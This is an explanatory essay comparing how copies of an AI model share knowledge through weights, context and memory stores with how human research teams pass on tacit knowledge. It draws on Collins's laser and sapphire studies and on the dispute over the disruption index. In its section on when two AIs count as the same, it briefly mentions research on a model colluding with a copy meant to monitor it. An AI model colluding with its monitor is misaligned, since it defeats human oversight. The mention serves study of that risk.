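# Shared weights and separate contexts: how copies of an AI model exchange ideas

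## What do copies of an AI model share, and what does each one hold alone?

A large language model is a computer program trained on a very large body of text to read text and continue it. Once the model is trained, its developer can run as many copies as the hardware allows. Developers now put several copies to work on one job. Carlini's *Building a C compiler with a team of parallel Claudes* describes how sixteen copies of Claude, a model made by the AI company Anthropic, wrote a 100,000-line compiler (a program that translates source code into machine instructions). The work took nearly 2,000 sessions and cost $20,000.

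Copies of an AI model working as a team have more in common than any group of people, because they all share what the model learned in training. But they do not share a memory that updates as they work. What one copy learns during a job stays with that copy until a message, a file or some other channel passes it on. How copies exchange ideas, and what resources the exchange takes, therefore depends on where a running system can store knowledge.

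### The parts of a running model

A model's *weights* are the numbers, billions of them in a large model, that are set during training and determine how it responds. Every copy has the same weights, and running the model doesn't change them. A model reads and writes text in units called *tokens*. OpenAI estimates that a token is about four characters of English, so 100 tokens are roughly 75 words. Beckmann and Butlin (2026) explain in *Where is the Mind?* that the computation passes through the same weights once for each token. Each pass produces a probability for every possible next token, and the software picks one at random according to those probabilities.

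An *instance*, or copy, is one running session of a model, with its own input and history. Its history makes it a single instance, whichever machines it runs on. Beckmann and Butlin describe a conversation whose successive turns run in New York, Texas and California, and a single chip can work on many conversations at the same time.

The *context* is the text and other input that an instance can currently take into account, including its own earlier output. Its maximum size is called the *context window*. Anthropic's *Context windows* likens the context to "working memory" and distinguishes it from the text used in training. Current Claude models have a window of a million tokens, about 750,000 English words by OpenAI's estimate. Instructions, documents, the output of every program the instance runs, and the reasoning it writes out before it answers all count towards this limit. Recall also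 gets worse as the context grows. When the window is nearly full, the software can prompt the model to summarize the session, then replace the original with the summary. This is called compaction, and Anthropic's *How context affects Claude's performance and cost* warns that it can lose details.

Reprocessing a long context for every new token would waste a lot of computation, so the software stores the intermediate results in the *key-value cache*. For each token, in many small units of the network called attention heads, the model computes two lists of numbers: a key, which works like an index entry for the information at that position, and a value, which encodes the information. At a later token, the model computes a query, compares it with the stored keys, and mixes in each value in proportion to how well its key matches. In Llama 3 70B, which has 8 such heads in each of 80 layers, Beckmann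 and Butlin count 64,000 of these links from the first 100 tokens to the next one, and they estimate that frontier models are at least 20 times that model's size. The text and the weights determine what the cache contains, so another copy of the model could read the same text and compute the same keys and values, apart from small differences that the hardware can introduce.

The last part, the *memory store*, lies outside the model. It is a set of files or a database that an instance can read from and write to. Anthropic's *Using agent memory* describes one version, a collection of text documents that looks to the instance like an ordinary folder. Without a memory store, every session starts with a fresh context, and whatever the instance has built up is lost when the session ends.

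### Learning on the job leaves the model as it was

Weights could in principle change while a model is in use, but developers seldom let them. Tablan, Taylor and Bernhem (2026) explain in *Learning on the Job* that an update requires training hardware, risks damaging old abilities, and calls for a new round of evaluation and safety tests. *In-Cell Learning* (2026) presents an exception, a method by which a released model keeps updating its own weights. It also explains that operators avoid this because a benchmark report or safety review refers to one exact set of weights, and no longer describes the model in use once those weights change.

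So when an instance learns something while working, the change is in its context. The same is true of an *agent*, a model whose software lets it take actions such as running programs or editing files. *Memento-Skills* (2026) concludes that an agent with fixed weights can adapt only through its input.

Tablan and colleagues tested how much agents improve when they can save lessons outside the model. They gave agents 97 customer-service tasks at a simulated bank, four times each. The basic agent could search some 700 policy documents but kept nothing between attempts, and its success rate stayed flat. Other agents wrote a lesson to a memory store after each attempt and could look it up later. With Mistral Large as the model, success rose to 1.6 times the baseline when the agent learned only whether it had succeeded, and to 2.6 times when it also received the correct solution after a failure.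 With corrections, Claude Sonnet 5's success rate rose from 24.8% to 39.7%. The three researchers work for the company that makes the memory store, and because the tasks repeat, an agent that has received a solution may only have to recall it. But the weights did not change during the experiment. All of the improvement came from text stored outside the model, so a copy without access to that text would have started at the same level as the first one.

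### From the most shared to the least

Every copy of the model has the same weights, and each has its own context. The people who set up a team of copies can arrange the several layers between the weights and the context as they like.

| Layer | Who has it | When it changes | How long it lasts |
| :- | :- | :- | :- |
| Weights | Every instance of the model | When the developer trains and releases a new version | As long as anyone runs that version |
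| Common instructions | Every instance on the job | When someone edits them | Until someone replaces them |
| Shared files | Every instance with access, once it has read them | Whenever one of the instances writes | Until someone deletes them |
| Private memory | Successive sessions of one agent, or for one user | When one of those sessions writes a note | From session to session, until someone deletes it |
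| Private context | One instance | With every token | Until the session ends or compaction replaces it |

Common instructions are the text every instance on a job loads at the start. In Claude Code, Anthropic's programming tool, all members of a team load the same project file, tools and written procedures, according to Anthropic's *Orchestrate teams of Claude Code sessions*. The lead instance also writes a brief for each of the others. They don't receive the lead's conversation, so they lack anything it has worked out but not put in the brief. If the project file is edited later, an instance that is already running still has the old wording in its context until it reads the file again.

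Most of a team's common knowledge accumulates in shared files. According to Anthropic's *Multiagent orchestration*, agents working together in one session share a file system, but each has its own conversation history. A team can use the file system as a *shared workspace*, a common directory or log where instances post findings for the others to read. An instance with access to a finding doesn't know it until the text enters its context, where it takes up space. Two instances that edit the same file can overwrite each other's work.

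Private and shared memory use the same technology and differ only in access rights. Anthropic's *Built-in memory for Claude Managed Agents* gives the example of an organisation-wide store that agents can only read, alongside stores for individual users that agents can both read and write. In one respect, even private memory is a message from one copy to another, because the instance that reads a note on Thursday is not the one that wrote it on Tuesday. The later instance has the note but not the context of the work that led to it.

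The private context is the most detailed layer and the shortest-lived. It holds the dead ends, the half-tested explanations and the order in which things happened. An operator can save the transcript after a session ends, but it is then just a file on disk that no instance has in its context. The key-value cache expires even sooner. For most members of a Claude Code team, Anthropic keeps it for five minutes by default, or for an hour at a higher price.

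### Two copies, one problem, one day

Suppose two copies of a model, A and B, start investigating one morning why the training of a small speech-recognition system breaks down after a few hours. They have the same weights, instructions and description of the problem, but no shared files. B examines the training data, and A examines the training procedure. By evening, A has found that smaller training steps, the usual remedy, make no difference. It has also found that the log files record times in the wrong time zone, which took two hours to notice. Finally, it has found that training breaks down sooner on one particular machine, and it suspects, but hasn't yet tested, that this machine rounds numbers differently from the rest.

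Before anyone sends a message, B has no information about A's day, because B's context doesn't mention it and B's weights have not changed since nine.

B could still guess a good deal about A's work. Because it reasons as A does, it can work out what it would have done with A's half of the problem and use that as a rough guide to what A did. It would probably guess that A began with smaller training steps. It could predict how A sets up a comparison, what A would accept as evidence, and perhaps even how A names its folders. It could also list the likely causes, with rough odds on each, from what both copies learned about such failures in training.

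B's guesses get worse as the day goes on. The software draws each token at random, so even two copies with identical contexts can start in different directions. A bigger problem is that A's later experiments depend on the results of its earlier ones, which B has not seen. B would have guessed even the first result wrong, because smaller steps usually help and here they did not. B also could not work out the time zone or the odd machine by reasoning as A does, because these are facts about one laboratory that no training text contained. Failed attempts, hunches and local conventions like these make up *project knowledge*, which is what someone has learned during one piece of work. Even when B guesses correctly, it can't tell without asking A or repeating the experiment.

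### When are two AIs "the same"?

Whether A and B are one AI or two depends on what one counts, and researchers have proposed several ways of counting. *Different senses in which two AIs can be the same*, a post on the Alignment Forum, a discussion site for AI safety research, separates the most useful ones for this purpose:

- **Weights.** In the strict sense two AIs are the same only if every weight is identical. In a looser sense it is enough that both descend from the same first, general stage of training, even if later training has changed them in different ways.
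- **Context.** Do two actions come from the same running text?
- **Activations.** These are the numbers a model computes on its way through a text, the key-value cache among them. Two actions share activations if the same model produced them and their contexts begin with the same stretch of text.
- **Memory.** Can both read the same memory store?

Context and activations usually go together, but a small change can separate them. If a model writes some code and is then asked in the same context to look for security flaws, its criticism draws on the same activations that produced the code. If a new instruction is placed before all of this text and the model is asked again, nearly all of the text is the same, but the model has to recompute the activations for everything after the instruction. The post deals with collusion, for example between a model and a second copy that is supposed to monitor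 it, so it also covers whether two AIs earned the same rewards or played the same role in training.

By these tests, A and B are the same AI in their weights. They share context and activations up to the point where their days diverged, and they share no memory. If an operator gave them a shared memory store that evening, only the answer about memory would change.

Others draw the boundary elsewhere. *The Artificial Self* lists six things an AI might mean by "I": the weights, a character, a single conversation, a model together with its tools and memory, a succession of related models, and all the instances running at once. Chalmers, in *What We Talk to When We Talk to Language Models*, argues that people who chat with a model are talking to a virtual entity tied to the memory of one conversation. If the service switches to a different model halfway through, Chalmers still counts one conversation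 partner, because the text carries over. Beckmann and Butlin count two, because they think the links between tokens inside a single model give an instance its continuity. This dispute matters much less for copies of one model, because any copy that receives the complete text can rebuild those links.

*The Pando Problem* compares AI models with Pando, a grove in Utah of about 47,000 genetically identical aspens that grow from one root system. Cutting down one trunk leaves the others standing. The comparison fits because each copy of a model is both a separate thing and part of a larger one, but it is misleading about how knowledge moves between copies. Roots can carry water from one trunk to another, whereas fixed weights carry nothing between instances and are more like the genes the trees share.

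In human research, small, close-knit teams have an advantage in *tacit knowledge*, the unwritten knowledge that passes between people as they work together, while large teams need a lot of communication. Do shared weights give a group of copies the small team's advantage at any size? And how much of the communication that a large team needs can shared weights remove, when whatever each copy learns at work begins in a context that no other copy can see?

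## What do close-knit human research teams pass on without writing it down?

The idea that scientists rely on tacit knowledge comes from the physical chemist Michael Polanyi, who published *Personal Knowledge* in 1958. The sociologist Harry Collins, who has spent much of his career watching physicists work, defined it in a way that researchers can apply in a laboratory. His paper *Tacit Knowledge, Trust and the Q of Sapphire* (2001) counts as tacit any knowledge or abilities that scientists can pass on by personal contact but that "cannot be, or have not been" put into formulae, diagrams or instructions. This includes both skills that nobody could write down and details that nobody has written down, and many of Collins's examples are such details.

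### A laser that nobody could build from the papers

Early in 1970 a Canadian defence laboratory announced the TEA laser, a gas laser that worked at atmospheric pressure when no one else had got much beyond half of that. The equipment cost between £500 and £2,000, and anyone who had built the simplest version before could build another in a few days. In the summer of 1971 Collins found seven British laboratories that had built one or were trying to. He interviewed people at all seven, and later at the five North American laboratories that had helped bring the technique to Britain.

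Collins (1974) reports in *The TEA Set* that nobody he had spoken to had built a working laser from written sources alone, although several had tried and there was plenty to read by then. The laboratories that succeeded had all visited or telephoned a place with a working laser, or had exchanged staff with one. Two attempts failed because the adviser "had all the particulars" but had never built a laser.

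Fifty years later, in Physics Today's *Q&A* (2021), Collins described one thing missing from the papers. The laser needs a large, heavy capacitor. The circuit diagram was correct but didn't show how long the wires should be, so someone working from it would naturally stand the capacitor on the bench. The wire from there to the top electrode was then too long, which gave it too much inductance (a resistance to sudden changes in current), and the laser would not fire. Anyone who had seen a working model built a metal frame to hold the capacitor up beside the electrode.

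Contact with an expert did not guarantee success either, because the experts did not fully understand their own device. One source laboratory gave another equations for the curved shape of the electrodes, along with the impression that the machining had to be very precise. The laboratory that took this advice couldn't make the electrodes, and lost perhaps six months and £2,000. Meanwhile, another British group had built a working laser with electrodes filed roughly from templates, and an American group had built one using lengths of aluminium banister rail.

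Collins admits he chose a case that suits his argument. The field was new, so nobody had learned its tricks as a student, and in experimental work much of the skill is visible in the apparatus. Some of the trouble also came from bad or guarded writing. Laboratories published the early articles mainly to show that they had got there first, and a member of the Canadian laboratory said that an article never contained enough for others to repeat the work. A much better article later included scale drawings, manufacturers' part numbers and instructions for making a special tool. An American laboratory set out to build a laser from it, but first telephoned the authors. After the call, the laboratory decided to make the electrodes from a different material, and Collins published before he knew whether the laser had worked.

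### Why sapphire rang longer in Moscow

The quality factor, or Q, of an object measures how slowly its vibrations die away. Physicists planning new gravitational-wave detectors wanted mirrors with a very high Q. For about 20 years, Vladimir Braginsky's group at Moscow State University had been reporting values of up to 400 million for sapphire at room temperature. Groups at Stanford, Caltech, Perth and Glasgow tried to repeat this, but none got above about 50 million until the summer of 1999. Some Western scientists doubted the Russian figures.

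To measure Q, the experimenter hangs a small crystal in a loop of thread inside a vacuum chamber, sets it ringing, and tracks the decay with a laser. This is harder than it sounds because energy leaks away through the thread, the clamp that holds it and the remaining air, and every leak makes the Q look lower than it is.

In 1998 members of the Glasgow group spent a week in Moscow, and a Moscow scientist whom Collins calls Checkhov then spent a week in Glasgow. They did not measure a high Q in either place. Checkhov left a piece of sapphire behind, and the Glasgow group tried 20 different suspensions on it over three weeks without measuring a Q above 20 million. When they wrote to him, he checked his notebooks and found that this piece was not as good as he had told them. He came back in the summer of 1999 with another piece, and after a further week they measured a Q above 100 million, the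 first in the West. A member of the Glasgow group later repeated the measurement at Stanford with no Russian present.

Checkhov brought some new techniques, such as hanging crystals on fine Chinese silk instead of the steel piano wire Glasgow had used. But the leader of the Glasgow group thought they had mostly learned patience. They had been taking the same reading several times in a morning and accepting it, whereas Checkhov would spend days changing one small thing after another before he believed a low result. The visits also created trust. After a few days in Moscow, the Glasgow scientists were convinced that the Russian values were real, though they had not yet seen one, and this kept them going through months of failure.

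Patience of this kind is partly knowledge of how hard a job is, and Collins thinks authors could write some of it down. They could state how many months and runs the first success took, and how many an experienced person still needs. The visits may not have been strictly necessary, since an Australian group briefly mentioned in July 1999 that it had replicated the Russian result independently, using tungsten wire.

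### Five kinds of tacit knowledge

Collins distinguishes five kinds of knowledge that move by personal contact.

*Concealed knowledge* is what researchers leave unpublished because they want to keep it to themselves or because the journal has no room. The laser builders seldom refused a visitor, but many answered questions without volunteering anything, and one told Collins that he always told the truth, "but not the whole truth".

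*Mismatched salience* is more innocent. A new experiment has any number of variables that might matter, and the two parties pay attention to different ones, so the expert doesn't realize what needs saying and the learner doesn't know what to ask. Glasgow had hung its crystals on threads about as long as those in a full-sized detector. Checkhov made his as short as he could, since a short thread is less likely to vibrate in step with the crystal and draw off its energy. A book by the Moscow group even had a drawing of a very short thread, but a reader could easily take it for a simplified sketch. (Collins isn't sure that this case was free of concealment.)

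*Ostensive knowledge* can be conveyed by pointing or touching but not by words or pictures. The thread needed a little grease where it met the crystal. With too little it stuck and slipped, and with too much the crystal wobbled. There is no unit for the right amount, and the Glasgow experimenter judged it by looking at the band of grease left on the crystal. Checkhov sometimes greased the thread by running it across the bridge of his nose or behind his ear. The Glasgow group copied him, found that some people's skin worked better than others', and began to record in the laboratory notebook whose grease they had used.

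*Unrecognized knowledge* passes when a learner copies an expert's habit and neither knows that it matters. An earlier version of the sapphire paper, *Tacit Knowledge, Trust, and the Q of Sapphire* (Collins, 2000), gives the example of the varnish that Stradivari taught his apprentices to use on violins, whose importance had only just come to light.

The last kind is *uncognized or uncognizable knowledge*, which covers things people can do without knowing how they do them. The standard example is speaking one's native language correctly. Even algebra depends on such abilities. Teachers explain how to move a term to the other side of an equation, but no one teaches that *x* means the same in chalk as in print. Philosophers dispute whether science could ever spell out such abilities, and Collins leaves the question open. He found none of this knowledge passing between the Moscow and Glasgow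 groups, because both already had it from their training as physicists.

Some of these kinds of knowledge are much easier to write down than others. Concealed knowledge needs a willing author and more pages, and mismatched salience needs someone to ask the right question. People often write down unrecognized knowledge once the science has advanced, or build it into equipment that works when switched on. Ostensive and uncognized knowledge are harder to write down, and the learner may have to be in the room to pick them up.

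### Do small teams have an advantage?

Collins's two studies each follow a technique from one laboratory to another, but neither compares small teams with large ones. Still, it seems reasonable that people who work in one room would share more tacit knowledge than the members of a large project, most of whom never work side by side. If so, small teams might do better at work that depends on half-formed ideas.

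The best-known evidence that they do comes from Wu, Wang and Evans (2019), in *Large teams develop and small teams disrupt science and technology*. They analysed more than 65 million papers, patents and software projects from 1954 to 2014. To separate new directions from improvements on old ones they used the *disruption index*, which Funk and Owen-Smith had proposed two years earlier. It sorts the later papers around a given paper into three groups:

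- nᵢ papers cite it but none of the works in its reference list;
- nⱼ papers cite both it and at least one of those works;
- nₖ papers cite at least one of those works but not the paper itself.

The index is then

D = (nᵢ − nⱼ) / (nᵢ + nⱼ + nₖ)

and runs from −1 to 1. Suppose five later papers cite the paper alone, two cite it together with its references, and three cite only the references. Then D = (5 − 2) / 10 = 0.3, so the paper is mildly disruptive. The idea is that when a paper really changes the subject, people stop citing what came before it. Watson and Crick's 1953 paper on DNA scores 0.96.

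The preprint of the study, Wu, Wang and Evans (2017), *Large Teams Have Developed Science and Technology; Small Teams Have Disrupted It*, reports that as teams grow from one member to fifty, papers fall by 70 percentiles in the disruption ranking, patents by 30 and software by 50. Solo authors are as likely as teams of five to write a paper in the top 5% for citations, but 72% more likely to write one in the top 5% for disruption. The pattern held in 90% of disciplines. Engineering and computing were the consistent exceptions, possibly because the database leaves out the conference papers in which those fields publish much of their work. *SciSciNet*, a public collection of publication data, shows the same decline across 48.6 million publications.

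In raw units the effect is tiny. Each extra author goes with a drop of 0.00027 in D, or 0.00018 when the comparison is between papers by the same scientist. At the same-scientist rate, a scientist's papers score about 0.002 lower with a team of twelve than with a team of two, on a scale two units wide. The fall in rank looks large because most papers score very close to zero, so a small change in D can move a paper past millions of others. Still, about two thirds of the effect remains when scientists are compared with themselves, which suggests that it isn't only due to different people choosing different team sizes.

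### Teams in one city and teams in several

Distance might be a better test of tacit knowledge than team size, since it limits personal contact directly. In *Remote Collaboration Fuses Fewer Breakthrough Ideas*, Lin, Frey and Wu (2023) compared teams in a single city with teams spread over several, using 20 million papers from 1960 to 2020 and 4 million patents from 1976 to 2020. The disruption index was above zero for 28% of papers by single-city teams and 22% of papers by teams whose members were more than 600 kilometres apart. For patents, the shares were 67% and 55%.

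Most of this gap disappears in a fairer comparison. When the three researchers controlled for field, period, team size, career age, the range of the members' knowledge, how closely they had worked together before, and the individual authors, the share of disruptive papers fell from 20.4% to 19.5%, a drop of about one percentage point instead of six. The share of disruptive patents fell from 58.2% to 56.5%.

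They also looked at who did what, using 89,575 statements of author contributions from *Nature*, *Science*, *PNAS* and *PLOS ONE*. When the same scientist moved from a local team to a remote one, the chance of helping to conceive the research fell from 63% to 51%, while the chance of performing experiments barely changed (42% to 43%). The chance that two given authors conceived the research together fell from 34% to 28%. In remote teams, this chance was lowest, at 23%, when one author had ten thousand times as many citations as the other. In local teams, the same gap had almost no effect.

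This fits Lin and colleagues' proposed explanation that early ideas are tacit and hard to share at a distance, whereas later technical work follows instructions that people can send. But they measured only distance and job descriptions, and inferred that tacit knowledge was the reason. Another possible explanation is that remote colleagues often join a project because they own an instrument or a dataset, in which case nobody expected them to help conceive it.

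### The quarrel over the disruption index

All of this rests heavily on one index, which many researchers distrust. One problem is missing data. A paper with no recorded references can't have any later papers in the second or third group, so it gets the maximum score of 1 as soon as anyone cites it. *Dataset Artefacts are the Hidden Drivers of the Declining Disruptiveness in Science* (2024) reports that in a random sample of such papers, 93% did have references in the original document. Leibel and Bornmann (2023) reviewed the literature in *What do we know about the disruption index in scientometrics?* and concluded that the index needs more validation before anyone uses it to evaluate research.

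A subtler problem is that a longer reference list can lower a paper's D without any change in its ideas. Suppose the paper with a D of 0.3 had also cited one famous work. One of the five papers that cited it alone also cites the famous work, so that paper now counts as citing both the paper and its references. Ten other papers cite the famous work but neither the paper nor its other references, and they now count toward the total. D falls to (4 − 3) / 20 = 0.05. Large teams tend to cite more, so they tend to get lower scores.

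Petersen, Arroyave and Pammolli (2024), in *The disruption index suffers from citation inflation*, allowed for such changes in citation practice and found that disruption rises slightly with team size. The difference between teams of two and teams of 25 was 0.09 standard deviations, which they describe as the level of noise. Lin, Li and Wu (2025), in *Team Size and Its Negative Impact on the Disruption Index*, replied that this analysis counted only five years of citations, and that small teams' work takes longer to be noticed. They reproduced the positive result with a five-year window, but with windows of ten years or more, disruption fell as team size grew, even when they controlled for reference length.

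Leibel and Bornmann (2025), in *Introducing multiverse analysis to bibliometrics*, tested whether small teams are more disruptive by running the whole range of statistical models that a reasonable analyst might have chosen. Small teams were robustly more disruptive, but the difference was so small that the researchers doubt it matters in practice.

Huang and Xie (2026) reopened the argument in October 2026 with *Large scientific teams are more, not less, disruptive*. They studied 47 million papers and randomly deleted references from those by larger teams until their lists were as short as those of solo authors. The small-team advantage then reversed, whether they counted two years of citations or thirty, so the length of the window can't be the whole explanation. But random deletion can introduce a bias of its own. A solo author's ten references are probably the ten that mattered, while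 the ten left from a large team's forty may not include the work it actually built on, and a paper will look more original than it was if its main predecessor has been deleted. Huang and Xie acknowledge that deletion changes which predecessors are left, and they treat the result as a diagnosis of the index, not as proof of a cause.

They also proposed a replacement, which scores a paper against one reference at a time and averages the results. On this measure, disruption rises from 0.19 for solo authors to 0.25 for teams of ten or more. Given one paper from a list of recognized breakthroughs and one ordinary paper, the new measure ranks the breakthrough higher 94% to 98% of the time, depending on the list, compared with 26% to 79% for the old index.

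Lin, Yang and Wu (2026) answered within the month in *Large Teams Consistently Develop Science*. Their example is a Nobel-winning 1995 paper that reported making a Bose–Einstein condensate, an extremely cold state of matter, in sodium soon after another group had made one in rubidium. This major advance built on an earlier one, and the old index gives it −0.55, but the new measure gives it +0.61. If a paper has 1,000 citations and one of its references has only 150, the score against that reference can't fall below 0.7, even if every paper that cites the reference also cites the newer paper. Most reference lists contain many such little-cited works, which pull the average up. Of 107 Nobel-winning papers that the old index classed as developing earlier work, the new measure classed 106 as disruptive. A measure can therefore be good at identifying prizewinning papers without being able to distinguish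 those that disrupt earlier work from those that develop it.

That is a good objection to the new measure, but it doesn't fully restore the old finding. Lin and colleagues show that, among papers with equally long reference lists, those by teams are more likely than those by solo authors to score in the bottom 5% of the old index. So large teams do more of the work that strongly develops earlier ideas, but it doesn't follow that small teams do more of the work that overturns them. The direction of the effect currently depends on how one treats the reference list, so it would be unwise to rely on it much.

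### Is it size, or how people work together?

In *Synergy, not size*, Zheng and Hou (2025) analysed 14 million papers in 19 fields and concluded that a "synergy factor" accounts for roughly 75% to 85% of the link between team size and disruption in fields such as computer science, physics and biology. The factor is supposed to capture the benefits of collaboration minus its costs. If synergy meant that people knew each other's ways of working, this finding would directly support the importance of tacit knowledge.

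Zheng and Hou calculate the factor from how common each team size is in a field, assuming that scientists choose the sizes that work best. It peaks at about four authors in physics, six in biology, and one in philosophy. Every team of five in the same field therefore gets the same value, whether its members have shared a laboratory for a decade or met last month. Because the factor depends on team size, the result may show little more than that disruption doesn't change linearly with team size. The paper seems to have received no formal reply.

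*The critical role of fresh teams in creating original and multi-disciplinary research* (2020) did look at whether team members had worked together before, by counting how many had never published with any of the others. Teams made up entirely of such newcomers wrote more disruptive papers than teams of old collaborators, and the gap was wider in larger teams. The study uses the same disputed index, but its result suggests that tacit knowledge built up over years of joint work is not the main source of disruptive ideas.

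### How much can tacit knowledge explain?

Solo authors are the most disruptive group in Wu and colleagues' data. They have no teammates to learn from, so shared tacit knowledge can't explain why the smallest teams are more disruptive. At most, a lack of it holds larger teams back. A solo author can use everything they know without putting it into words, but each person added to a project lacks that unspoken knowledge.

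Wu and colleagues don't use tacit knowledge to explain why small teams are more disruptive. The main explanation on Wu's project page, *Small Teams Disrupt*, is that small teams draw on older and less popular work, probably because they have more to gain from a risk and less to lose. Walsh, quoted in The Conversation, adds that a small team can change direction more easily when something unexpected turns up. One result in the preprint supports explanations of this sort. Small teams with grants from several large government agencies were no more disruptive than large teams. Their members presumably worked as closely as other small teams, but they had a plan to keep to, or had needed a safe proposal to get the money.

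The figures on distance give a rough upper limit on how much tacit knowledge contributes to disruptive research. Papers by remote teams are six percentage points less likely to be disruptive before any controls, and about one point less likely with full controls. The smaller figure may underestimate the effect of contact, because one of the controls is how closely the authors had worked together before, and tacit knowledge builds up through working closely together. The larger figure is surely too high, since it includes differences between fields, periods and people. The true effect would also include other benefits of being in the same place, such as chance meetings and easier scheduling, and no one has measured how much of it comes from tacit knowledge.

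Collins's evidence is much more direct, but it supports a narrower claim, about whether a group can get a difficult new technique to work at all and how long that takes. A group that had read about a technique for years without getting it to work could succeed after a week beside someone who had already done it.

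## How much tacit knowledge does every copy get from the shared weights?

The Glasgow physicists needed a visitor from Moscow because the two groups had learned their craft separately. Copies of a model all start a job with the same knowledge, which training put into their weights. It includes things that nobody could have written down as instructions. How much of a close-knit team's tacit knowledge this covers depends on which of Collins's five kinds it is, and even more on when it arose.

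### From grammar to grease

Uncognized knowledge, which people use without knowing how, is the easiest kind for weights to supply. Models write grammatical English without consulting a list of rules, and every copy does it equally well. The weights also supply much of what students absorb over years in a discipline, such as how to lay out a proof, what a control experiment is for, and when a result looks too good to be true. Two copies therefore have as little of this knowledge to teach each other as the Moscow and Glasgow physicists had.

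Unrecognized knowledge, such as a habit that matters without anyone realizing it, also comes with the weights if training formed it. If a model tends to check the units before it runs a simulation, all its copies do too, without having to learn the habit by watching each other. The weights don't carry a habit that one instance picks up during a task. Suppose an instance restarts a program before every run, and the restart happens to clear a corrupted file. Neither it nor a copy that skips the restart will know why only the first gets good results.

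Mismatched salience should be rare between copies at the start, because they tend to find the same things important. But they also tend to overlook the same things. A team made up of copies of one Glasgow physicist would have hung every crystal on a long thread, and no one would have asked about it. The copies' agreement about what is important fades during a project. After a day with a faulty machine, an instance watches for rounding errors, while a copy that spent the day on something else doesn't.

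The laser builders concealed things because they had rivals. Copies can't conceal from each other what they all learned in training, and on a joint job they have little reason to conceal the rest. They may still leave things out of a report because it has to be short.

The weights contain ostensive knowledge only to the extent that someone has described it. A model may well have been trained on Collins's published account of the grease on the sapphire experimenters' thread, but no copy learns from it how much grease is right for a particular crystal.

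### Do the weights hold tacit knowledge at all?

Some philosophers doubt that a neural network can have tacit knowledge in the first place. Budding (2025), in *What Do Large Language Models Know?*, argues that it can, using a definition by the philosopher Martin Davies. On this definition, a system has tacit knowledge of a rule when nobody can read the rule off from its parts, but one internal mechanism produces all the behaviour that fits the rule. Davies sets three conditions:

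- **Semantic description.** The inputs and outputs must mean something.
- **Causal systematicity.** Inputs with a common meaning must pass through a common mechanism. A system that has memorized each answer separately fails this condition.
- **Syntactic structure.** Those inputs must share some property that sets the mechanism off.

Davies thought neural networks fail the last condition, because a network represents the word "coffee" by a slightly different pattern of activity in each phrase. Budding replies that the patterns needn't be identical. In a language model, words with similar meanings get similar patterns, and that similarity is enough for them to follow the same path through the model.

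Budding's evidence is an experiment by Meng and colleagues, who changed a small part of the weights of GPT-J, an early language model, so that it placed the Eiffel Tower in Rome. The new location mostly carried over to paraphrases, and most unrelated facts stayed as they were. If the model had stored every sentence about the tower separately, only the edited sentence would have changed. Budding calls this evidence preliminary. Some edits failed to spread or spread too far, and a later study found that edits elsewhere in the network worked about as well, so the method may not show where a fact is stored.

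Even if Budding is right, we learn little about Collins's kind of tacit knowledge. Davies would count the location of the Eiffel Tower as tacit because of how the network stores it, but Collins would call it explicit because any guidebook gives it. The experiment suggests that weights hold more than a list of sentences, but it doesn't show whether they also hold what experts leave unwritten.

### The paper that physicists ignored

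Collins thinks models mostly don't acquire tacit knowledge. Collins and Thorne (2026) argue in *Large Language Models and Scientific Discourse* that expert judgement forms in conversation within small, closed groups, and that models learn from writing and have no access to those conversations.

Their main example comes from a 2014 study. A physics professor had written a paper arguing that gravitational-wave detectors could not work. Collins sent it to several physicists in the field and asked if they would follow it up. One praised the text, equations and figures and said, "This man knows how to write a scientific paper." The physicists still decided to ignore it. They had never heard of the author or the journal, the author had achieved little, the paper and the journal kept citing the same few people, and the paper read like one more attack on relativity.

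Collins and Thorne accept that a model might arrive at similar criteria from written sources alone. But they think physicists would be unhappy to rely on a statistical measure of what is popular, because it would also reject every good new idea. Physicists make exceptions, sometimes out of respect for the person making the claim. They gave some attention to Joe Weber's claim that his type of detector was orders of magnitude more sensitive than anyone had believed.

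Most of the reasons the physicists gave concern the journal, the author's record and the citations, which a model could look up. Collins and Thorne don't report showing the paper to a model, so their example explains how physicists decide but doesn't establish that a model would decide differently.

There is also evidence that weights can hold judgements nobody has spelled out. In *Verifiable, Articulable, and Tacit Components of Preference*, Spangher, Huang and colleagues (2026) collected 317 million human judgements of 2.8 million texts, including which papers a conference accepted, which code changes a project adopted and which jokes readers liked. They compared models trained directly on these judgements with the best written criteria and computer programs that several automatic methods could find. The trained models predicted the judgements better in every field. Written criteria and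 programs captured at least 85% of the predictable preference in code, mathematics, journalism and law, but only 61% to 85% in humour, fiction and peer review.

The gap was wider where more people took part in the judgement, which fits Collins's view that some tacit knowledge belongs to a community. Spangher and colleagues ruled out several other explanations but did not call the unexplained part of the gap tacit knowledge. If even some of it is, training can give every copy some expert taste. But the training needed many recorded verdicts, and a physicist who glances at a paper and puts it aside leaves no record.

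### A goat or a car?

Collins and Thorne also ran a test based on the Monty Hall problem. A contestant chooses one of three boxes, one holding a car and two holding goats. The host, who knows where the car is, opens another box to show a goat and offers to swap the contestant's box for the remaining one. Swapping raises the chance of winning the car from one third to two thirds. In their version, the players are the few survivors of an apocalypse.

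In late April 2025, Collins and Thorne put this question to 20 models, and all 20 advised swapping. Fourteen people also answered, and ten of them gave replies that Collins and Thorne considered usable. All ten took into account that a survivor might prefer the goat, which gives milk and meat. Anyone who wants a goat should keep the first box, because it has a two-in-three chance of holding one. Collins and Thorne conclude that models repeat what people have already written about a puzzle and have nothing to draw on when the puzzle is new.

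The comparison wasn't quite even. Two of the four excluded replies were just "yes" and "no", with no mention of goats. The question also doesn't say what the contestant wants, so a reader who takes it for the standard puzzle could reasonably give the standard answer.

The models are also several generations old. If current models passed the same question, we couldn't tell whether they reasoned better or had learned the answer from discussions of the paper, as Collins and Thorne predicted would soon happen. A fair retest needs a new, unpublished puzzle.

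Research mathematics is a better test because it has questions that no text has answered. Collins and Thorne write that models fail when the written record doesn't discuss a question. *Where Polanyi Meets Galois* (Chuma, Otsuka and colleagues, 2026) cites the July 2026 counterexample to the Jacobian conjecture, a long-standing problem in algebra. The counterexample came from work with the AI model Fable, and nobody had written it down before, so Collins and Thorne's general claim is wrong.

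Collins and Thorne make an exception for what they call hypernormal science, where experts agree so completely on the rules that research consists of solving set puzzles. Parts of mathematics may come close to that. A short calculation confirms the counterexample, but a physicist deciding whether a strange paper deserves a week's work can't settle the question by calculation.

Chuma and colleagues, whose paper is openly speculative in places, add that some knowledge remains tacit even in mathematics. In systems such as AlphaProof, a program checks the finished proof, but the system uses its learned weights to judge which approaches are worth trying. Nobody can state the standard behind those judgments, though every copy of the system has the same one.

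### Can a model explain what experts can't?

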